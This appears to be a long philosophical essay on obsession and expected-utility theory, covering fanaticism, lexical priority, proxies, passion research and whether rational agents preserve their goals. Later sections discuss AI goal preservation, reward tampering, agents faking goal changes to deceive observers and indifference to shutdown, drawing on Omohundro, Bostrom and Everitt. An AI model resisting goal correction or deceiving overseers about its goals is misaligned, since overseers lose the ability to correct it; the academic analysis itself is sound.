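Wilkinson thinks we should distrust the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, because people are bad at reasoning about small probabilities. He cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false positive is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in a million. The same caution applies to the devil's offers, because the feeling that each swap is a bargain is also an intuition about small differences in probability and numbers too large to imagine.

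He also argues that if one lottery is at least as good as another, it should remain so when we multiply every prize by the same number. Bounded utility violates this principle. The agent in the example prefers a 1% chance of 200 units to one unit for sure, but prefers 1,000 units for sure to a 1% chance of 200,000. This is hard to defend if the units are lives saved, but it is what we would expect if they are stamps and she wants a large collection but doesn't much mind whether it is enormous.

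Bounded utility doesn't rule out every long shot. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was as good as the present. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the historians are right. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true. If the historians are right, the world is already so near the upper limit of utility that the benefit to everyone adds almost nothing. So the second policy may have higher expected utility.

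One drawback of fanaticism resembles compulsive gambling. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. She wins 2 units of utility if the first heads comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. Each possible result contributes 1 to the game's expected utility, which is therefore infinite. She therefore prefers playing to any prize the game can give her, and would trade whatever she wins for another turn.

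Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak further assumptions, a fanatical agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. They imagine our descendants choosing between building a utopia and researching how to get an infinite payoff, which they are nearly certain is impossible. If they were fanatical, they would probably spend almost everything on the research. They would continue even as they grew more confident that it was hopeless, and would stop only once they were completely certain, which might never happen.

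Much of the positive case for fanaticism rests on the idea that what happens in faraway places shouldn't affect which of our own options is better. If value has an upper limit, faraway events can affect this, because happy lives in distant galaxies may already have brought the total close to the limit. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that the idea that faraway events shouldn't matter leads to trouble if applied without restriction.

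Russell's proof uses a lottery W that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives with the odds of the St Petersburg game, and two lotteries, X and Y, with the same odds but one life fewer in each prize. W is better than either, so if faraway events make no difference, W here and W again in a distant galaxy should be better than X here and Y there. But Russell links the lotteries with an extra coin toss. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap. Either way, X and Y together create exactly as many lives as the two copies of W, so the two copies can't be better than X and Y.

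Russell finds that restricted versions of the principle can still support fanaticism, and says he doesn't know whether it is true. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson has since defended an argument of this kind against the objection. According to a summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, sceptics about fanaticism should prefer a permissive middle position, on which an agent's preferences are incomplete (they have "preferential gaps") and are neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism.

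The case for fanaticism is weakest where a person's own life is concerned. One defence of maximising expected value is that it works out best over many repetitions, but nobody lives long enough for one-in-a-million gambles to average out. Wilkinson accepts that this looks like a good reason to avoid fanatical choices when only one's own life is at stake, and he limits his defence to moral decisions. His defence therefore gives little support to a collector who risks everything on a minute chance of a gigantic collection. She is still consistent, since the axioms permit both bounded and unbounded utility for gambles with finitely many outcomes.

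### Lexical priority

Even if a collector gives stamps a huge weight, enough other goods can outweigh them. If she values a stamp as much as a million dinners with friends, she would give it up for a million and one, provided that each dinner was worth as much to her as the last. If stamps have lexical priority for her, no number of dinners would be enough. She compares options by stamps alone and considers everything else only to break ties, as someone alphabetising names looks at the second letter only when the first letters match.

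Such an agent violates continuity. Suppose she ranks three outcomes from worst to best:

- no new stamp and plenty of friends
- a new stamp and no friends
- a new stamp and plenty of friends

Continuity requires her to be indifferent between the middle outcome and some gamble between the best and the worst. But she prefers the middle outcome, where she is sure of the stamp, to any gamble that might leave her without it. A gamble without that risk is just the best outcome, which she prefers to the middle one. So no odds make her indifferent between the gamble and the middle outcome.

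Her preferences can satisfy the other three axioms, but no ordinary utility function represents them. Representing them takes two utilities in order of priority, one for stamps and another for everything else. The second would matter only when her options tied exactly on stamps. In practice that would hardly ever happen, because almost anything she did, even going out to dinner, would slightly change her chances of finding another stamp.

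An expected-utility maximiser can't be obsessed in this absolute way, though she can come as close as we like. If w is 1,000 and she has ten hours to divide, only unusual choices would show that she gives her friends any weight. She might, for instance, accept a one-in-a-million risk of losing an hour with her stamps to gain an extra hour with a friend.

Lexical priority isn't always a sign of excess. Many ethical theories give some duties priority over any amount of other goods. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, recommend it for artificial agents, so that an instruction to shut down outranks whatever task the agent is doing. If the instruction had only finite weight, evading it could be the better option when the task was valuable enough. We might call a collector obsessed if she wouldn't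 sell a stamp at any price, but call someone loyal if she wouldn't betray a friend at any price. Their preferences may have the same structure; the difference lies in what they care about, which the axioms don't restrict.

### Proxies that have stopped working

A goal can also dominate someone's choices because she has lost sight of what it was for. This can happen when the goal is a proxy, which is something she pursues because it is easier to measure than what she actually wants and usually goes along with it. For example, someone who wants to be healthy might aim to walk 10,000 steps a day. Then she injures her knee, and her doctor warns that long walks will make it worse, but she still paces the corridor late at night to reach her total, even though the walking no longer serves her health.

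If she hasn't taken in the warning, she has a false belief about what walking will do for her. She needs to update it, like the person with the umbrella who hears a new forecast. Once she believes her doctor, walking has a lower expected utility than resting, and she should stop. Her final goal is still health. In this case, her obsession with steps is a mistake about means, and we can use expected-utility theory to criticise it without judging what she ought to want.

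If she believes the warning and keeps walking, she may be acting against her own preferences, perhaps from habit, or she may have come to want the steps for their own sake. Her walking looks the same in both cases, but we might tell them apart by asking how she would respond to an offer to be just as healthy without counting another step. If she would accept with relief, the steps were still only a means to health. If she would feel that she had lost something, they have become a final goal, and she learns from her doctor's warning only what harm she will do herself by pursuing it.

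These cases are easy to confuse from the outside, and the person herself may not know which one she is in. Someone who took up chess to make friends and now plays alone against a computer every night may have forgotten why she started, or she may have discovered that she likes chess better than company.

### Obsession in psychology

Psychiatrists use the word "obsession" more narrowly, for recurrent, intrusive thoughts, images or urges that the sufferer typically doesn't want. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may keep thinking her hands are contaminated, and wash them again and again to relieve the anxiety, even though she believes they are clean.

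Whether a compulsive hand-washer prefers to wash depends on what we mean by preference. If her choices reveal her preferences, she prefers washing, because the relief is worth more to her than the damage to her skin. If preferring something means judging it the better choice, she may prefer to leave her hands alone and wash them anyway. On that reading, her preferences are fine, but she has trouble acting on them. On either reading, she differs from a stamp collector who loves her stamps and wants to keep sorting them.

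Many people whose friends call them obsessed fall somewhere between the two. In *Les Passions de l’Âme*, Vallerand, Blanchard and colleagues (2003) studied people with a passion, which they define as a strong inclination towards an activity that someone likes, finds important, and puts time and energy into. They distinguish harmonious passions from obsessive ones. A person with a harmonious passion has taken up the activity freely, can decide when to do it, and fits it in with the rest of her life. A person with an obsessive passion also likes the activity but feels compelled to do it, perhaps because her self-esteem depends on it or because she can no longer control the excitement.

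To measure the difference between harmonious and obsessive passion, the researchers asked 539 college students to think of an activity that was dear to them and rate 34 statements about it on a scale from 1 to 7. They then used a statistical analysis of the answers to cut the list to seven statements for each kind of passion. One of the harmonious statements is "This activity is in harmony with the other activities in my life", and one of the obsessive statements is "I have a tough time controlling my need to do this activity". Everyone gets a score for both kinds, and the two scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.46. After the researchers controlled for this overlap, conflict between the activity and the rest of life correlated with obsessive passion (0.50) but not significantly with harmonious passion.

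In another of their studies, 59 recreational cyclists in Québec filled in the questionnaire in August. Six months later, when icy roads made cycling dangerous, the researchers asked who was still riding. The 17 who still rode had averaged 4.47 for obsessive passion in the summer, against 2.83 for those who had stopped. The groups hardly differed in harmonious passion or in how much they had cycled in August, about 9.7 hours a week in both. So people's sense of being compelled to cycle predicted who would persist, while the time they spent cycling didn't.

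The study was small, and it counted winter cycling as rigid persistence without asking the riders for their reasons. A rider with good tyres and no car might have had a practical reason to continue. The researchers' comparison of 146 gamblers at the Montréal casino relies less on outside judgement, because about half of them had just asked the casino to ban them. The gamblers who asked to be banned averaged 5.12 for obsessive passion, compared with 2.93 among regular players. However, they were recalling how they had felt before deciding to quit, and that decision may have affected their answers.

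Later results are mixed. *Perceived stress and harmonious passion*, an article about entrepreneurs, cites several studies in which teachers with more obsessive passion for their work were closer to burnout. But *Linking Passion for Work and Emotional Exhaustion in Indonesian Firefighters* reports that harmonious and obsessive passion were both associated with less conflict between work and family. An obsessive passion may do less harm in a job that rewards it.

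### Endorsed and unendorsed preferences

An agent endorses a preference if, on reflection, she is content for it to guide her choices. Endorsement is a preference about her preferences, and it can differ between two people who behave alike. One collector who spends every free hour on stamps may think the time well spent, while another who does the same may wish every Sunday night that she had called her sister.

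A person can endorse an activity without endorsing how much it controls her. In the student study, obsessive passion correlated with valuing the activity highly, and it correlated more strongly than harmonious passion with seeing the activity as part of oneself. So an obsessive passion needn't feel alien, whereas a clinical obsession typically does. A musician may love the violin and think of herself as a violinist, but still resent being unable to leave it alone for a weekend.

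Revising an obsessive preference would mean different things for these people. The walker with the injured knee values her health and needs only to learn that the steps no longer serve it. The gambler who asks the casino to turn her away already wants to stop, so she needs to bring her actions into line with her judgment, which she might do by weakening the urge or by putting the casino out of reach. Neither has to give up anything she wants on reflection.

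A collector who endorses her passion is harder to help. She may have constant returns, unbounded utility or a strict priority for stamps, and she may know exactly what she gives up for them. If she revised her preference, she would exchange a goal she endorses for one she now cares about less. Her family might welcome the change, but it would make things worse by her present standards.

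## Would an expected-utility maximiser want to change its main objective?

Suppose the collector who cares only about stamps could take a pill that would make her care only about her garden. An expected-utility maximiser would evaluate taking the pill as it would any other option, but according to a well-known argument, it is almost never the best one.

The argument comes from research on artificial intelligence, though it applies equally to people. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to protect their utility functions. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this goal-content integrity, and he repeated the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It has four steps:

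1. An expected-utility maximiser judges every option, including a change of goal, by the utility function it has when it chooses.
2. If it changes its final goal, its later self will act on the new goal.
3. An agent that pursues something else will usually do less for the old goal than one that still pursues it.
4. So, by the agent's present utility function, changing the goal usually has a lower expected utility than keeping it.

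The collector has ten days left to collect. With her present aim she expects to get 8 stamps a day, or 80 in all. As a gardener she would still get perhaps 2 a day from her post, or 20 in all. Taking the pill would therefore leave her with 60 fewer stamps.

If there were a 10% chance that someone would slip the pill into her tea, she could expect 74 stamps (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20) instead of 80, so she would also trade up to 6 stamps for a lock on the kitchen door. The later she took the pill, the fewer stamps she would lose. She would lose 6 with one day left and none after the tenth day.

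Even if an agent keeps its old goal, adding a new one can leave the old one less fulfilled. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that resists being made to like checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. A change can also turn an agent against its old goal. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined an arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to burn books.

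The collector refuses the pill because it would get her fewer stamps. She doesn't need to be proud of her aim or attached to it. For a similar reason, Bostrom dislikes Omohundro calling such tendencies "drives". Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom also stresses that the argument covers only final goals. If her favourite dealer closes, the collector will happily give up the goal of visiting his shop.

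### Gandhi and the pill

A popular thought experiment illustrates the same point. In the version told by erratio, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, Gandhi is a perfect pacifist who is offered a pill that would make him want to kill. He would refuse it because he foresees that the pill would lead him to kill people, and he doesn't want people to die. Assuring him that he would enjoy the killing and never regret it wouldn't help, because he would then be even more certain to keep killing.

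Even if the collector would be far more successful as a gardener, she can't justify the change by saying that her new utility function would give her life a higher number than the old one could. Utilities have no absolute size, so numbers from different functions can't be compared. To choose between the two aims she needs a single standard, and the only one she has is her present aim. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) make this point in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* with a machine that wants to produce paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. It will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and the goal of making paperclips is likely to lead to more.

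The objection is more convincing if the collector also wants to be happy, but then her present utility function already includes happiness. Suppose she would be content on all ten days as a gardener but on only two as a collector. If a contented day is worth 5 stamps to her, keeping her aim scores 90 (80 + 10) and changing it scores 70 (20 + 50). If a contented day is worth 10 stamps, the scores are 100 and 120, and she should take the pill, giving up stamps for something else she already wants.

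People often seem happy to let their final goals drift. Bostrom suggests this may be because they don't know precisely what those goals are, in which case some apparent changes of goal may really be discoveries about goals they already had. This explanation doesn't apply to the collector, who knows precisely what the final goal is.

### Three agents that can rewrite their goals

The argument for goal preservation assumes that the agent judges the future by its present utility function and foresees how it would behave with a different one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models mathematically what happens when either assumption fails.

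In their model, the agent does two things at each step. It makes a move in the world, and it selects the utility function it will have at the next step. If mₜ is its move at step t, its whole action is

aₜ = (mₜ, uₜ₊₁).

The agent keeps its goal by selecting the utility function it already has. It then receives a percept, which is whatever it observes. A utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every history of moves and percepts. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is also between 0 and 1. The highest possible total is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

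Everitt and colleagues compare three agents. If hₖ is the history up to and including step k, then at the first step a hedonistic agent tries to maximise the expected value of

u₂(h₁) + γ·u₃(h₂) + γ²·u₄(h₃) + …,

so it judges each stage of its future by the utility function it will have by then. The other two agents use their present utility function throughout:

u₁(h₁) + γ·u₁(h₂) + γ²·u₁(h₃) + ….

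An ignorant agent calculates as if it would keep choosing as it does now, whatever utility function it selected, while a realistic agent takes into account that its later self will act on the new function.

| Agent | Which utility function judges the future? | Does it allow for changes in its own conduct? | What does it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at each later step | Makes no difference | Adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
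| Ignorant | Its present one | No | May change its goal or not |
| Realistic | Its present one | Yes | Makes only changes that are harmless by its first goal |

Their example is an intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface. It types a move, such as knight to f3, and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The program's first utility function is the latest reward, which its designer hopes it will earn by playing well. But because of a bug in the interface, the program can type a certain command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that gives every history the value 1.

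The hedonistic program types the command. If it could average 0.6 a step by playing honestly, its total would be 6 when γ is 0.9, but with the new utility function it gets 10. The first theorem generalises this. Let u′ be the utility function that always equals 1, and let π′ be a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that always selects u′. Then for every policy π and every history h,

V(π, h) ≤ V(π′, h) = 1/(1 − γ),

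where V is the value by the hedonistic agent's standard. Nothing can beat a goal that is always satisfied, and any move in the world will do equally well alongside it. The program no longer has a reason to play good chess. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its imaginary success. In a milder one, it doesn't care whether anyone switches it off.

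For the ignorant program, the command seems to have no consequences. The second theorem considers two policies, π and π*, that differ only in the change they make to the agent after some history h. By the ignorant agent's standard,

V(π*, h) = V(π, h).

It therefore has no reason either to change its goal or to keep it. An ignorant stamp collector would expect 80 stamps whether or not she took the pill, so she might take it because she liked the taste. An agent can make this mistake without meaning to change itself. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer, which changes how it behaves from then on.

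The realistic program foresees that if it types the command, it will stop trying to win. By its present utility function that would be a loss, so it keeps playing chess. The third theorem covers every change such an agent makes. Let π₁ be its first policy, chosen to be the best by u₁, and let πₜ be the policy it has by step t, after any number of changes. If Q₁(h, a) is the total it can expect, by u₁, from taking action a after history h, then

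Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

for every history that its own choices can lead to. However often the agent has rewritten itself, what it does next is as good by its first utility function as what it would have done if it had never changed.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent still chooses the best actions by u₁ and considers a new policy that would choose a worse action after some percept. The model gives every percept a positive probability, so that choice would lower the expected total. Keeping the original policy would be better, so the agent wouldn't select the new one. Any policy it does select must therefore also choose the best actions by u₁, and the same reasoning applies to that policy's choices.

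The theorem doesn't forbid every change. For example, the agent could halve all the numbers in its utility function, since this wouldn't change its preferences. An earlier result, by Bill Hibbard in 2012, showed only that at least one best policy never modifies itself, which is true even of ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues show that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, however it breaks ties.

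Of the three agents, only the realistic one behaves as Omohundro predicted. It also best fits the usual idea of an expected-utility maximiser, which uses its present preferences to choose among acts, counting its own later conduct among their consequences. Everitt and colleagues admit that such an agent does well by its first utility function almost by definition, calling the result "nearly tautological". Their theorem is more useful for showing what an agent must get right to keep its goals safe from its own modifications.

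The hedonistic agent is harder to classify. Miller and colleagues discuss a similar machine, which has an internal meter that records its progress towards a goal and discovers that it can turn up the meter directly. They argue that the machine hasn't changed its final goal, and that we were wrong about the goal, which was always a high reading on the meter. Omohundro makes a similar point about a chess robot that stores its number of wins in a register. If its utility function refers to the register, it can increase the number without playing chess, but if the function refers to games actually won, altering the register achieves nothing.

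An agent that keeps its goal may still not pursue it as its designer hoped. The realistic chess program won't replace its utility function, but that function is the reward it receives. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the program tampering with the chessboard software to get a high reward without winning.

### What the theorems leave out

In the model, the agent can make any change to its goals at any step, and it knows exactly what each change will do. Both assumptions exaggerate an agent's powers. Everitt and colleagues chose the first deliberately, because if an agent that could make any change would make only harmless ones, an agent with fewer opportunities should be no worse. The second is more of a problem, because an agent that misjudged the effects of a change might accidentally damage the goal it was trying to protect.

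They also assume that the utility functions and the percepts don't depend on which utility function the agent selects. The agent therefore can't have preferences about its own goals. Other people are part of the world that supplies the percepts, so they can respond to what the agent does, but they can't notice that it has changed its goal and treat it differently as a result.

This assumption makes sense for a program alone with a chessboard. But employers, lenders and spouses try to find out what someone really wants before they rely on her. The main exceptions to goal preservation arise when others can discover an agent's goals in this way.

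### Being paid to change

Suppose a neighbour offers the collector 70 stamps to take the pill. With the 20 she happens to find later, she would end up with 90 stamps, compared with 80 if she refuses, so she takes the pill. Any offer above 60 stamps would be enough, provided that the gardener she is about to become can't sell them.

A less successful collector would change her aim for fewer stamps. If she expected to get 15 stamps with her present aim and 5 without it, an offer of 11 more would be enough. Omohundro similarly suggests that a very poor artificial agent might take money to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products. He thinks that a defeated military system would accept a new utility function that preserved some of its goals rather than be destroyed, and that a criminal system might agree to care about the law to avoid prison.

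Miller and colleagues give three conditions that are likely to hold in most cases where an artificial agent wants to change its utility function:

- It expects to do better by its old utility function if it makes the change.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Others can at least partly observe its utility function.

They regard the first condition as probably both necessary and sufficient, and think that it will usually hold only if the other two do.

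The first condition can hold even if the agent already chooses the best behaviour by its old utility function. It might seem that the agent could adopt any better behaviour while keeping its old goal, but Miller and colleagues describe a case where it can't. A villain holds a gun to the agent's head and has a scanner that can read its utility function. He will shoot the agent and destroy everything it values unless it changes that function. No behaviour that leaves the old function in place will satisfy him, so the best plan by the old function includes replacing it.

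The neighbour doesn't have a scanner, so the collector could pretend to take the pill. If he believes her, she gets his 70 stamps and still collects 80, which makes 150. If he doesn't, she has only her 80. If he catches her with probability q, she can expect 80 + 70(1 − q) stamps from pretending, compared with 90 from actually taking the pill. She should pretend unless q is above 6/7, or about 86%. The neighbour can work this out too, so he should pay only if he has a very good test.

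An agent can also try to cheat even when the change is genuine. The collector might arrange for a friend to slip her an antidote once the neighbour has paid. As a gardener she would no longer want it, so the friend would have to trick her. Miller and colleagues expect artificial agents to look for such hidden mechanisms left by their former selves, and other agents to be wary of them. This searching and wariness both reduce what an agent can gain by changing.

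### Promises, threats and bargains

An agent may also change its goal to commit itself. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, an artificial agent wants Alice to be nice to it and promises her a reward if she is. Suppose her being nice adds 10 to the agent's utility and giving the reward subtracts 3. Once Alice has been nice, the agent ends up with 7 if it keeps its promise and 10 if it breaks it. Alice foresees that it will break its promise, so she isn't nice and the agent gets nothing.

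If the agent visibly gives itself a new final goal of keeping promises, strong enough to outweigh a loss of 3, Alice can trust it, and it ends up with 7 by its old utility function. It will then pay the reward, even though under its old goals it would have preferred to cheat at that point. The agent accepts this when it changes its goals because nothing less would have persuaded Alice.

Concern for its reputation can sometimes keep an agent honest too, since an agent that cheats may find no partners later. But Miller and colleagues point out that a reputation is less reassuring if agents can change their goals. The agent could cheat Alice and then win back everyone's trust by making itself honest. If everyone knew that such a change was possible, failing to make it would look suspicious. They compare this to declining to cast a spell that would force you to tell the truth on a first date,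 which would suggest that you had something to hide.

An agent might also change its objective to make its threats believable. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might give itself a taste for revenge and let its enemies know. Revenge often wastes resources once the harm is done, so enemies may not believe a threat of it from an agent that cares only about its original goal. If they know the agent wants revenge, they may leave it alone, and it may never have to spend anything on revenge. An agent could also give itself a strong aversion to paying blackmailers, but it is hard to define blackmail in a way that doesn't also rule out ordinary purchases, such as paying the asking price for a cup of coffee.

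An agent can gain in bargaining by becoming hard to please. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly changes its preferences so that it would rather get nothing than accept less than $80, the other will probably settle for $20. But if both make the same change, they can't agree and neither gets anything.

Complete honesty can also be a mistake. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if he knows it is strong, destroy it if he knows it is weak, and only raid the surrounding fields if he can't tell. An agent that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever this is true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. It therefore loses the castle half the time. If everyone knows that the agent can lie, the attacker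 learns nothing from its announcements and only raids the fields. If the agent loses 10 units of utility when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, the honest agent loses 5 on average and the liar loses 2.

Two agents can gain by exchanging goals. In a comment on erratio's post, a reader imagines Alex, who has a talent for painting but cares only about how much good music people compose, and Beth, who has a talent for composing but cares only about good paintings. If they swap goals, Alex will happily paint and Beth will happily compose, producing more of what each originally wanted. A contract under which Alex paints and Beth composes would achieve the same result if each could rely on the other to do the work, so the change of goal makes up for a lack of trust, as it does with Alice.

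### A series of changes

Each of these changes scores well under the utility function the agent has when it makes the change, but a series of them may not score well under the first one. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. To make it binding, each changes its goals to give equal weight to both products, because it expects this to produce more of what it originally wanted.

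They then meet a more dangerous agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Under their shared utility function, the extra thumbtacks the three could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so both agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. Each of its two changes of goal was the best choice by the standards it held at the time.

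Nothing like this can happen to the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model, because nobody in the model can reward or punish it for its goals. The paperclip maximiser could have protected itself by building into its first change a rule against changing again unless the new change was also better by its original goal. But this would have made it a less attractive ally, since the thumbtack maximiser would have had reason to fear it might someday return to caring only about paperclips.

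Competition could make such changes large. If many agents are struggling to survive and the most trustworthy get the best allies, each can gain an advantage by giving a little more weight to its allies' interests and a little less to its original goal. Miller and colleagues think the survivors might end up with nearly the same utility function. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that a former paperclip maximiser would probably still give some weight to paperclips, because it would have agreed only to changes that increased the number it expected to make.

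### Changes without an audience

Some reasons for changing a goal, such as motivation, don't depend on anyone else's reaction. People often work harder at what they enjoy than at what is merely useful, so the collector might do better if she came to love postal history for its own sake. She would spend some time on reading unrelated to finding stamps, but she would also learn where to look. If this raised her daily total from 8 stamps to 9, she would get 90 in ten days.

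The risk is that the new interest will continue after it stops being useful, like the daily steps of the walker with the injured knee. Suppose her reading would reduce her total to 50 if postal history turned out to be no help. If p is the probability that it does help, she can expect 90p + 50(1 − p) stamps, which is more than 80 only if p is above 3/4.

An ideal expected-utility maximiser would not need to cultivate an interest as a means to her goal. If reading about postal history were the best way to get stamps, she would read about it however dull she found it, and stop when it no longer helped. Most people can't always get themselves to do what they judge best, so cultivating an interest makes sense for them.

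Omohundro and Bostrom both mention that storing a complicated utility function uses resources. If the collector had detailed preferences among stamps she would almost certainly never see, and remembering them took up room she could use for something else, she might do well to forget them. She would be unlikely to forget her main objective for this reason, since it affects almost everything she does.

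An agent may also have a final goal about its own goals. In Omohundro's deliberately strange example, an agent's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, so the best thing it can do is rewrite that function. Bostrom gives a more familiar example, an agent that wants, as an end in itself, to be motivated by compassion. Such an agent may change a main objective it disapproves of, but only if the disapproval is strong enough. The collector would take the gardening pill, which would leave her with 60 fewer stamps, if being less single-minded were worth 70 stamps to her, but not if it were worth 50.

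An agent whose impulses don't yet form a single utility function may be freer to revise them. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that has an impulse towards curiosity but isn't fond of it. On reflection, such an AI might decide that it had outgrown the impulse. A maximiser has already fixed how much each of its wants counts, and it has no separate standard for judging whether one counts too much.

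### A moderate collector's refusal

We might hope that an agent with several goals would be more willing to moderate the largest. The collector with diminishing returns who gives stamps a weight of 3 spends nine of her ten free hours on them and one with her friends. If x is her hours on stamps, her utility is 3√x + √(10 − x), which is 10 when x = 9.

Her family wants her to take a mild pill that would reduce the weight on stamps from 3 to 1. She would then spend five hours on stamps and five with her friends. By her present utility function, that week is worth 3√5 + √5, or about 8.9, which is less than her current week, so she refuses. She can agree with her family about how much her friends miss her and how little the ninth hour of stamps adds, and still refuse, because her utility function already accounts for both.

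If she took the pill anyway, she would be glad she had, because her new utility function assigns about 4.5 to the balanced week and only 4 to the old one. But she would be just as glad of her present aim if she kept it, so satisfaction with an aim is poor evidence that it isn't excessive. Whether she would be irrational to take the pill, despite ranking it lower now, is a separate question.

Her family could still bribe her to take the pill. Suppose they offer to do three hours of her chores every week, but only if she takes it. She would then have 13 free hours and divide them equally. That is worth 4√6.5, or about 10.2, by her present utility function. This is better than 10, so she accepts. The offer has to be conditional because if they did the chores anyway, she would spend 11.7 of her 13 hours on stamps.

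## Is it irrational to give up a goal one still holds?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that the collector would not be irrational to take the gardening pill, even though she would be giving up 60 stamps while stamps were all she cared about. On their view, an agent that drops a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because the failure comes only after it has dropped the goal.

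Some writers argue against Omohundro's and Bostrom's claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. That claim is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, the view that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals.

The argument depends on a distinction between means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, and ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. A chess player who studies endgames because she wants to win is being means-rational. If she asks whether winning is worth wanting, she is trying to be ends-rational. An ends-rational agent could have grounds for dropping a goal, so the interesting case is an agent that is only means-rational.

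Defenders of the convergence thesis can appeal only to means-rationality, because they want the thesis to cover any intelligent agent, whatever that agent wants. They can't appeal to the wrongness of killing to explain why Gandhi should refuse the pill. Nor can they say that an agent should keep a goal because losing it would make the agent worse off, since some artificial agents may have no well-being.

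In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and so is usually sensible. He denies only that means-rationality forbids giving the goal up. He does not predict that agents will give up their goals. A machine will keep a goal that a programmer has locked into it, but that isn't evidence of what rationality requires.

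### Marian's button

In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. If she doesn't press a certain button on the first day, she will lose this aim and never finish the wall. She knows all this, spends the first day painting, and doesn't press the button.

On day one, Marian wants the wall to be blue and is working towards that. On day two, she leaves it half blue, but she no longer wants it to be blue, so she isn't neglecting the means to anything she wants. It is therefore hard to say when she was irrational, if she was at all.

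A critic of the paper replied that she was irrational when she decided on day one not to press. She still wanted a blue wall then, and she knew she wouldn't get one unless she went on wanting it. Keeping the aim was therefore a necessary means to achieving it, like buying enough paint, and she knowingly gave up that means.

Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply, which they call the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to deprive oneself now of the means to achieve a goal later. If Marian poured away tomorrow's paint, she would wake up wanting to finish the wall and be unable to. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because then she will never fail to achieve a goal while she still has it.

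The critic answers that failing to achieve a goal does not make someone means-irrational. This seems right. If Marian does everything she should and an earthquake knocks the wall down, she fails without being irrational. If she forgets to buy paint but happens to find some in the shed, she succeeds despite being careless. Whether she is means-rational depends on how well her choices fit what she wants and believes when she makes them. On day one, her choice not to press fits both poorly.

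The exception also has odd results. Suppose Marian pours away the paint and also leaves the button alone. She won't want to paint tomorrow, so she won't fail at any aim she then has, and pouring away the paint has apparently become harmless. By the same reasoning, a mother who wants her children to inherit her house would have no means-rational need to make a will, because she will be dead and have no goals left to frustrate when the house goes to someone else. Southan and colleagues could insist that their exception covers only the loss of the goal itself, but their reason for it applies equally to the will.

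### Two ways of adding up the future

The two sides agree on everything that happens to Marian and her wall. They differ about which of her aims should judge it. Let sₜ be the state of the world at the end of day t, and let uₜ be the utility function she has that day. Her critics would have her maximise

u₁(s₁) + u₁(s₂) + u₁(s₃) + …,

which applies today's utility function to every day. Call this the fixed standard. One could also judge each day by the utility function she has when it arrives:

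u₁(s₁) + u₂(s₂) + u₃(s₃) + ….

This can be called the shifting standard. Apart from discounting and timing details, the same sums distinguished the realistic chess program from the hedonistic one in the 2016 model.

Suppose that today Marian assigns 1 to any day that ends with a finished blue wall and 0 to any other. Over the two days, the fixed standard gives her 0 + 1 = 1 if she presses the button and 0 + 0 = 0 if she doesn't. The shifting standard also gives her 1 if she presses. But if she doesn't press, and wakes up wanting only that the wall stay as it is, she scores 1 on day two without painting. She could do better by adopting that easy aim before starting work on day one, since she would then score 1 on both days.

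Critics therefore see a dilemma. Marian should press under the fixed standard. Under the shifting standard she need not press, but she would also have to replace every difficult aim with one she could hardly fail to achieve.

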